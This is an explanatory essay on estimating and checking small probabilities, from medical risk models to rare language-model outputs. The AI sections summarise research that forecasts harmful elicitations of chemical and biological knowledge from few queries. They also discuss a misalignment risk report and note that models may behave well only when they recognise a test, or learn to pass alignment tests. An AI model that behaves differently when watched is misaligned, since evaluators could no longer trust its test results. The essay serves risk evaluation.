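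All of these calculations require guesses about the base rate and the model's performance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces each guess with a probability distribution based on earlier studies. A computer draws a base rate, AUC and calibration from these distributions, simulates a validation study of a given size, and records the widths of the confidence intervals. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher can choose the size at which the average width meets the target or, more cautiously, the size at which 90% of the simulated studies meet it.

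They applied this to the covid-19 model, imagining that hospitals in London were planning a validation and knew the results from eight other British regions. The conventional method gave a sample size of 1,056 patients. The Bayesian method gave 1,064 for the average width and 1,181 for 90% assurance. In both cases, the calibration slope determined the sample size.

The method can also estimate how much a larger sample would improve decisions. Without the target for the slope, 522 patients would be enough, and going from 522 to 1,181 improved the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommended 522. They also noted that the error in the calibration curve would mostly be below 0.1, except at extreme forecasts. This argument for the smaller sample is reasonable at their decision threshold of 20%, but it does not apply at a threshold of 0.001, where decisions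 depend on the extreme forecasts.

Allowing for uncertainty about the base rate makes more difference when events are rare and the rate is poorly known. Suppose a researcher's best guess at the base rate is 0.001, with a 95% probability that the true rate is between 0.0005 and 0.002. The conventional formula gives 384,000 people for an observed-to-expected interval 0.2 wide. To have a 90% chance of an interval that narrow, the researcher needs about 600,000 people, because the study may find far fewer events than planned. Researchers who can extend the study could instead plan to stop once a fixed number of events has occurred.

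### What a smaller study can still claim

Many studies will never have 15 expected events in the band that matters, but they can still rule out large errors. About 530 cases with forecasts of 0.001 are enough to detect a true risk of 0.01. If users mainly worry about underestimated risks, the most useful result is an upper limit on the ratio of observed to expected events. When the forecasts in a band imply three events and none occurs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at 1, which is fairly good evidence that the forecasts are not too low on average. The upper limit is 2.6 when three events are expected and three occur, and 1.7 when ten are expected and ten occur.

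If a band has one expected event, a test at the same 2.5% level would miss a twofold underestimate 86% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Reporting the observed and expected numbers of events, with an exact interval for their ratio, is much more informative.

Researchers should also state whether a claim concerns the finished model or the method that produced it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, built a model to predict death after a heart attack from 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others, of whom 95 died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.76, with a conventional 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.92, so the forecasts were too high. A different sample of the original patients would have produced a different model, and allowing for this widened the interval to 0.57–1.02. The interval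 for the calibration slope widened from 0.91–1.34 to 0.67–1.58.

The conventional interval is the right one for a hospital that will use this exact model, because the model's forecasts are fixed. The wider interval is more useful to someone who expects the developers to refit the model, or who wants to know whether the developers' method would work as well with other data.

When individual studies are too small, Riley and colleagues suggest combining data from several studies or hospitals, which is easier if each publishes its observed and expected events for every band. Five hospitals with three expected events each would together have the 15 needed to detect a twofold underestimate. The combined ratio could still be close to 1 if the model underestimates risk at one hospital and overestimates it at another, and three expected events per hospital are too few to detect this.

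## Can a rare failure's probability be estimated before the failure is seen?

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in a billion. Three statistical methods can produce an estimate from thousands of cases instead, but each relies on an assumption that cannot be checked using its own data. Importance sampling and splitting steer the sampling towards failures, while extreme value extrapolation can work from cases without any failures.

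### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then gives each a smaller weight to compensate. If a case x has probability p(x) in real use and the tester draws it with probability g(x), its weight is p(x)/g(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the number of cases tested. Like the weighted counts used in recalibration, this estimate is right on average as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every case that can fail.

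Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is in a rare dialect, and the chatbot fails on 10% of these requests and on no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 10,000 ordinary requests would probably find no failures. If the tester instead draws half of the requests from the rare dialect, about 500 fail. Each failure is weighted by the dialect's share of ordinary requests divided by its share of the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 500 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.00001, which is correct, with a standard error of about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 50 million requests to be as precise.

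The tester has to know which kinds of request are likely to cause failures. If the chatbot also fails on 1 in 100,000 of the other requests, its true failure rate is twice as high. But the 5,000 other requests in the test have a 95% chance of containing no failure, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If they contain one failure, its weight is about 2 and the estimate is 0.00021, about ten times the true rate. The estimate is still right on average, but a tester with the usual result would see 500 failures, a small standard error and no sign that the estimate was too low.

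### Splitting

Splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of less unlikely stages and multiplies their probabilities. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing values of the score s, and failure means reaching L_K, then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

For a self-driving car in a simulator, the score could be how close the car came to a collision. The tester simulates 1,000 trips and keeps the 100 that came closest. The tester then makes ten copies of each and alters the copies slightly at random, for example by making another driver brake a little later. The tester rejects alterations that make a trip safer than the least dangerous of the 100, and accepts the others at rates that keep each kind of trip as common as it would be in real use. The result is 1,000 trips typical of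 the most dangerous tenth.

After five such stages, the trips are typical of the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. If 200 of these 1,000 trips end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2 in a million. The standard error would be about 22% of the estimate if the altered copies were independent, but it is larger in practice because they resemble each other. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to reach 22%.

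This method finds only failures that develop through near misses. Suppose that on 1 trip in 100,000 a sensor fails and the car crashes without warning. The first 1,000 trips have a 99% chance of containing no such crash, and the method discards the uneventful trips on which one might have happened. The true rate would then be six times the estimate.

### Extreme value extrapolation

In extreme value extrapolation, the analyst fits a curve to the highest scores observed and extends it to the score at which failure occurs, without creating new cases. The method is justified by extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of cases above a high score falls by a constant factor for each additional point.

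Suppose failure occurs at a score of 13. In 1,000 tests, 100 cases score above 3, ten above 5 and one above 7, so the share of cases above a given score falls tenfold every 2 points. A score of 13 is four such steps above 5, which gives an estimate of 1/100 × 1/10⁴, or 1 in a million.

With only ten scores above 5, the estimated slope will typically be off by about a third by chance. Over four steps, that error changes the result by a factor of about 18 in either direction, so estimates between 1 in 18 million and 1 in 55,000 would be unsurprising. The shape of the tail is also uncertain. A heavier tail, in which the share falls tenfold each time the score rises by 40%, would also put ten cases above 5 and one above 7, but it implies a failure rate of about 1 in 70,000. The choice of tail mattered in the same way for the rain forecasts described earlier. Fitting the data cannot show that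 the curve continues unchanged beyond the highest score.

### Small language models with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem for language models as estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. Wu and Hilton argue that this matters even for behaviour too rare to appear in training, because a model may receive far more inputs in use than in training, and some users will search for inputs that make it misbehave.

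Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the usual kind of neural network for language), with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (pieces of text) from eight sources, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. The rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest score as the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

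Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One sampled tokens more often if they raised the target's score on average. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. This let it find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores, without searching for an input that triggers the event. The simpler one measured how far the target's score was below the highest score and fitted a bell-shaped curve to these gaps. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split the model's activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined each run's first part with every run's second part, which turned 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

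QLD assumes that the two parts are independent. If 1 run in 10,000 has a suitable first part and 1 in 10,000 has a suitable second part, QLD's estimate is 1 in 100 million. But if the same runs always have both, the true probability is 1 in 10,000. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still tend to be extreme together, so a lack of correlation does not rule this out.

To grade an estimate p̂ of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss,

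p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For small probabilities, the log score instead penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The bell-shaped curve was barely better than assigning every token the same best-fitting constant. Changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because the larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

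Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could be useful, because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Suppose a program fails whenever the first 30 bits of a cryptographic hash of its input are all zero. No known search finds such an input faster than random guessing, but we can calculate that the probability of failure is about 1 in a billion if we assume the hash behaves randomly. The estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption.

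### Splitting inside a language model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the same models and input sources. It alters the activations instead of the text because activations can be changed by tiny amounts, while replacing a single word can have a large effect. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

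The method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. It then repeatedly discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and alters the copies, using the fitted distribution to keep them plausible. The method relies on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the observed activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly for hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tails. The method also assumes that real text could produce the extreme activations it finds, which may not be true.

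They also proposed a new loss, because the Itakura-Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + c)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant c keeps the loss finite. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. At α = 1.5 the penalties are about equal, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and c = 0, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. The table shows the approximate penalties with the constants Parulekar and Liu used in their main comparison.

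| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero, when the truth is 1 in a billion | 30 | 3,000 |
| Zero, when the truth is 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | 30 million |

The penalty for a zero therefore depends heavily on c, just as it depends on the value substituted for zeros in the log score. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied c over four orders of magnitude.

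At α = 1.5, splitting was the best method for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD for the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD beat splitting at all three sizes. QLD's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens, so it usually avoided the heavy penalty for underestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use, and that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer overestimates.

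But QLD's upward bias is only a pattern in these tests and may not hold in another model. Someone who wants a safety margin could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen factor. Splitting would need a large factor, because its errors varied more from token to token than QLD's did.

Importance sampling, the best approach in Wu and Hilton's comparison, often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which also removed the zeros. This adjustment probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody could make it for a deployed model, because it requires the probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate.

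Even the measured frequencies used as ground truth are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48%. Checking an estimate this way would usually take far too much compute for a large deployed model.

The events in these studies are also much simpler than the failures that worry developers. A developer could easily filter out a single dangerous token, but a harmful answer or series of actions can take countless forms. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and others that applies importance sampling to complete answers. The method makes a model more likely to answer a given request harmfully, then reweights the answers to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. This is closer to real use, but it estimates the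 risk for one request at a time, not for all the requests a model will receive.

### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value extrapolation to predict what would happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly generated answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even for a query the model refuses almost every time.

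The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A straight line on this scale means that ln p for the worst query shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For instance, suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for the worst of 100,000.

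For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p. This fit uses all the test queries, so the many harmless ones largely determine the forecast for the dangerous ones.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average errors on a logarithmic scale.

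| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time with the tail fit and 72% with the log-normal fit. A forecast that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. With the tail fit, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, if these figures cover the same forecasts. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

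Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk from many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller test, the researchers generated whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

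Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to billions of queries, but they tested it only on increases of up to about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, so the same error in the slope would produce twice as large an error in the forecast on a logarithmic scale. They also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If 1 query in 10,000 uses a new trick that makes the model comply, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, and the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Real attackers also change their queries once they see what works, which shifts the distribution.

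### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument about very small probabilities. An analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the analysis is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then 1 in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

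The result depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which is usually the hardest part to estimate:

| Probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

There is better evidence about how often analyses are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They consider this a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. An analysis can be wrong in its theory, model or calculations. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model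 left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, an influential analysis put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that it was wrong somewhere.

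Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that serious analyses contain errors. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster given a flaw may be very small.

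Ord and colleagues ask how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva must be to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. A disaster would kill everyone, about 6.5 billion people when they wrote, so its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think a figure that low needs a substantial argument of its own.

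*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster there was below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small makes the formula's first term practically zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the chance and consequences of error.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. But they argue that an estimate of 1 in a billion can be only slightly too high, while it can be far too low. Even if half of all flawed reports giving that estimate had overstated the risk, correcting them could lower the average by less than 1 in a billion, while correcting a single report that should have said 1 in 1,000 would raise it far more.

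Any argument could be flawed, but several independent arguments are less likely to all be flawed. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed, if their errors are unrelated. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used a series of such arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate could not shed their electric charge either, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. The third was that if they could shed it, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

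Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the *Challenger* space shuttle, considers a similar objection but calls it irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

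The argument also applies to itself, because it too could be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is 1 in a million, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The same formula applies to estimates of rare failures in language models. Suppose splitting gives a failure rate of 1 in a billion, but there is a 10% chance that the model can also fail in a way the score does not capture, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall estimate is then about 1 in a million. Running the splitting algorithm for longer would make the 1-in-a-billion figure more precise but would hardly change the overall estimate.

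### A company's claim that its risk is low

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. No catastrophe of this sort is on record, so nobody can check the rating by counting past events.

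Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

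In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the reviewers doubted that the analysis was sound but thought a disaster was unlikely even if it was not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's analysis is sound, and that there is a 30% chance it is unsound. If limited capabilities keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 when the analysis is unsound, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,700. If more capable models raised that 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the overall risk would be about 1 in 66, even though the analysis was just as likely to be sound. A reassurance based on limited capabilities therefore needs to be rechecked for each more capable model.

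Several lines of evidence support the claim about unknown severe misalignment, including experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the new ones, and tests of the new models' behaviour. Together they would be much stronger than any one alone if their errors were independent. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If models behave well only when they recognize a test, both the tests of the new models and the experience with earlier ones could be misleading.

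Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its claims, but they could not independently check whether that evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

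METR also judged a conclusion separately from its support when reviewing another risk, that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In November, with much greater access to non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

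*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. For example, good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Ord and colleagues suggest one way to make such claims easier to test. If an analysis also predicts how often smaller, more common accidents should happen, people can compare those predictions with what they observe. An AI company could forecast how many times its models will take a serious unauthorized action in the next three months, then publish the number it finds. Finding 20 after forecasting 5 would be good evidence against the analysis. If the company found 5, the analysis would have passed a real test, although a catastrophe could still happen in a different way from the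 smaller incidents.

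## How well calibrated are the risks used in medical screening?

Health services follow millions of people for years, and cancer registries record most of the cancers that develop, so medicine offers some of the best tests of small predicted risks. Calibration varies a lot in these tests. In one UK study, a leading breast cancer model was accurate for White women, but its forecasts were four times too high for other women. The two models used to select people for lung cancer screening in England both overestimated risk in volunteers, one by a factor of two.

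### How a predicted risk becomes an offer

England's lung cancer screening programme invites people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked to a lung health check. Staff enter each person's age, smoking history and other details into two risk models. Under NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), the programme offers a CT scan to anyone whose risk is at least 1.51% over six years on the American model PLCOm2012, or at least 2.5% over five years on the Liverpool model LLPv2. *Improving Lung Cancer Screening Selection*, a 2026 comparison, still treats these as the established UK thresholds.

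Thresholds depend on more than the harms and benefits to the patient. NHS England notes some evidence for a lower LLPv2 threshold of 2%, but that evidence comes only from modelling, and the lower threshold might lead to many more scans.

Most breast screening programmes invite women by age alone, and doctors use risk models to decide who needs more than the standard programme. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the cut-offs at a ten-year risk of 3% for moderate risk and 8% for high risk, according to *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence* (Petitjean, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024). In the United States, the threshold for risk-reducing drugs is 3% over five years, according to *Prospective validation of the BOADICEA multifactorial breast cancer risk prediction model* (Yang, Eriksson and colleagues, 2022).

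A 2026 US guideline uses a new set of equations called PREVENT to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke. According to Khan and Eaton's summary of the guideline, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend a statin or similar drug at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and may reasonably prescribe one at 3% to 5% after discussing it with the patient. A statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3%, if their cholesterol is high or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

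The last column of the table shows how many people who don't develop the disease would receive the offer for each person who does, in a group exactly at the threshold.

| Offer | Threshold | Unnecessary offers per necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan, England (PLCOm2012) | 1.51% in 6 years | 65 |
| CT scan, England (LLPv2) | 2.5% in 5 years | 39 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer, US | 3% in 5 years | 32 |
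| Statin after discussion, US | 3% in 10 years | 32 |
| Statin recommended, US | 5% in 10 years | 19 |

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a model does at a given threshold t. With n people, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of people who receive the offer and would develop the disease, and FP is the number who receive it and would not. At a threshold of 2%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/49, so 49 unnecessary scans cancel out one useful scan. Offering nothing to anyone has a net benefit of zero.

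Suppose that 1,240 of 100,000 people will develop a cancer. Model A sorts the 100,000 into three groups: 10,000 people with a true risk of 6%, 50,000 with 1.2% and 40,000 with 0.1%. It ranks them well, with an AUC of 0.78, but its estimates are twice the true risks. Model B is calibrated but can only separate 20,000 people with a risk of 3% from 80,000 with a risk of 0.8%, so its AUC is 0.64. The table shows what happens at a threshold of 2%.

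| Model | People scanned | Who will develop cancer | Who will not | Net benefit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with doubled risks | 60,000 | 1,200 | 58,800 | 0 |
| B, calibrated | 20,000 | 600 | 19,400 | 204 |
| A, after halving its risks | 10,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 408 |

Model A gives the middle group a risk of 2.4%, which is above the threshold, so the programme scans 50,000 people whose true risk is too low to justify a scan. Those scans cancel out everything the programme gains from the high-risk group. After the risks are corrected, model A's better ranking makes it twice as useful as model B.

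This comparison assumes that people act on the stated risks. If a programme can afford exactly 10,000 scans and gives them to the people with the highest scores, only the ranking matters, so doubling every score doesn't change who gets a scan.

### Breast cancer

Cancer researchers usually report the observed-to-expected ratio upside down. In the expected-to-observed form, a value above 1 means that the forecasts were too high.

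*Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tools for Stratifying Women into Risk Groups* (Velentzis, Freeman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies that compared 11 tools in 15 groups of women. No tool was consistently well calibrated across several studies, and adding breast density or genetic scores did not improve calibration. Most tools could identify a group at higher risk, but few could identify a low-risk group in different settings.

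That review's search ended in July 2021, before the two large tests of the latest version of BOADICEA. This model combines family history, lifestyle, breast density, rare variants in eight genes and a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of 313 common genetic variants. Petitjean and colleagues tested it, without breast density, on 217,885 White women in UK Biobank, a study of half a million volunteers. Over ten years, 6,838 of the women developed breast cancer, and the expected-to-observed ratio was 0.99 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.02). The forecasts also agreed well with the outcomes in each tenth of predicted risk.

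The rates in the last column below follow from the published shares of women and cancers in each of NICE's risk bands.

| Ten-year forecast | Share of women | Share of cancers | Women who developed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 2.0% |
| 3% to 8% | 41.2% | 56.6% | 4.3% |
| 8% or more | 2.8% | 7.9% | 8.9% |

The rate in the top band is slightly low, given that every forecast there was at least 8%. This is partly because some women were followed for less than ten years, but the model may also overestimate the highest risks. Among the 2,627 women with a harmful variant in one of the eight genes, the expected-to-observed ratio was 1.31, and the overestimation was clearest in the top tenth.

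In Sweden, Yang and colleagues tested five-year forecasts on 66,415 women, 816 of whom developed breast cancer. Without genetic data, the ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 0.92 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The forecasts were good in the lowest and highest tenths of risk but slightly too low in the middle. The full model had a ratio of 0.88, but only 5,693 women had all the genetic data, and the interval was wider (0.75 to 1.04). Including breast density seems to have caused most of the full model's shortfall, because the ratio was 1.00 without it.

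The Swedish results are weak evidence about very small risks. The full model gave 11.1% of the women a five-year risk below 0.33%, and these women might need less screening. If those forecasts were right, the women in this group with full genetic data had fewer than ten cancers between them.

Both studies also report calibration slopes very close to 1, but these add little to the results by tenth, which are much better evidence. In UK Biobank, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.99 to 1.00, whereas this number of cancers should give an interval of about 0.04 either side of the estimate. The figures match a line fitted without an intercept, whose slope mainly reflects whether the average forecast is right.

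BOADICEA's success is compatible with the 2023 review, which assessed whether tools work consistently in many settings. BOADICEA's record is only two studies, both led by researchers who develop it. The review also rated every tool as having a high risk of bias, partly because it required at least 100 cancers in every risk group. *A Systematic Review and Critical Assessment of Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Tools* (Mbuya-Bienge, Pashayan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same checklist to 37 studies of tools with polygenic scores and rated most of the studies as having a low risk of bias, so such ratings depend heavily on how reviewers interpret the checklist.

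### Why a calibrated model can rank poorly

BOADICEA's AUC in UK Biobank was only 0.66. This is compatible with good calibration, because the AUC of a calibrated model depends on how much the risks differ between people. Suppose the logarithms of the risks follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the disease is rare and the model is calibrated, the curve for women who develop cancer has the same shape but lies σ² further up. The AUC is then

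AUC = Φ(σ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.66 corresponds to a σ of about 0.58, so a woman one standard deviation above the middle has only 1.8 times the typical risk. An AUC of 0.9 would require a σ of 1.8, which makes her risk six times the typical one.

This approximation fits the data well. It implies that the 10%, 30% and 50% of women with the highest forecasts had 24%, 52% and 72% of the cancers. Petitjean and colleagues found 22%, 51% and 72%. The approximation also implies that the tenth of women with the lowest forecasts had a risk of about 1% and around 200 cancers, enough to check their average forecast to within about 14%.

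Better ranking requires new information about the women. A version of BOADICEA that used only age had the same expected-to-observed ratio as the full model, 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.56. Adding all the other risk factors raised the AUC by 0.10.

### Lung cancer

The lung cancer models rank people better than BOADICEA but are less well calibrated. *Comparative performance of lung cancer risk models to define lung screening eligibility* (Robbins, Alcala and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 273,789 current and former smokers in three British research cohorts. All the models predicted too many cancers in all three cohorts. In UK Biobank, the largest, the ratio of expected to observed cancers was 1.30 for PLCOm2012 (AUC 0.79) and 2.16 for LLPv2 (AUC 0.77).

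PLCOm2012 substantially underestimated risk in the lowest fifth of forecasts and modestly overestimated it in the higher fifths. LLPv2 tended to overestimate more at higher risks.

The two thresholds in the English protocol partly compensate for the difference between the models. Among people aged 55 to 74, the ratio of forecast to observed risk was 1.26 for PLCOm2012 and 2.25 for LLPv2. If these ratios also hold near the thresholds, a PLCOm2012 forecast of 1.51% means a true risk of about 1.2% over six years, and an LLPv2 forecast of 2.5% means about 1.1% over five. These true risks are much closer together than the forecasts. Robbins and colleagues also found that thresholds of 1.5% for PLCOm2012 and 2.3% for LLPv2 would select the same number of people.

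Adjusting the threshold cannot correct errors that differ between groups. Both models overestimated risk most in the least deprived areas. The table shows the true risk that corresponds to each threshold in each deprivation quarter of UK Biobank, assuming that the quarter's average ratio applies at that threshold.

| Area | PLCOm2012 ratio | True risk at 1.51% | LLPv2 ratio | True risk at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
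| Least deprived quarter | 1.64 | 0.9% | 3.06 | 0.8% |
| Second | 1.57 | 1.0% | 2.78 | 0.9% |
| Third | 1.39 | 1.1% | 2.20 | 1.1% |
| Most deprived quarter | 1.06 | 1.4% | 1.49 | 1.7% |

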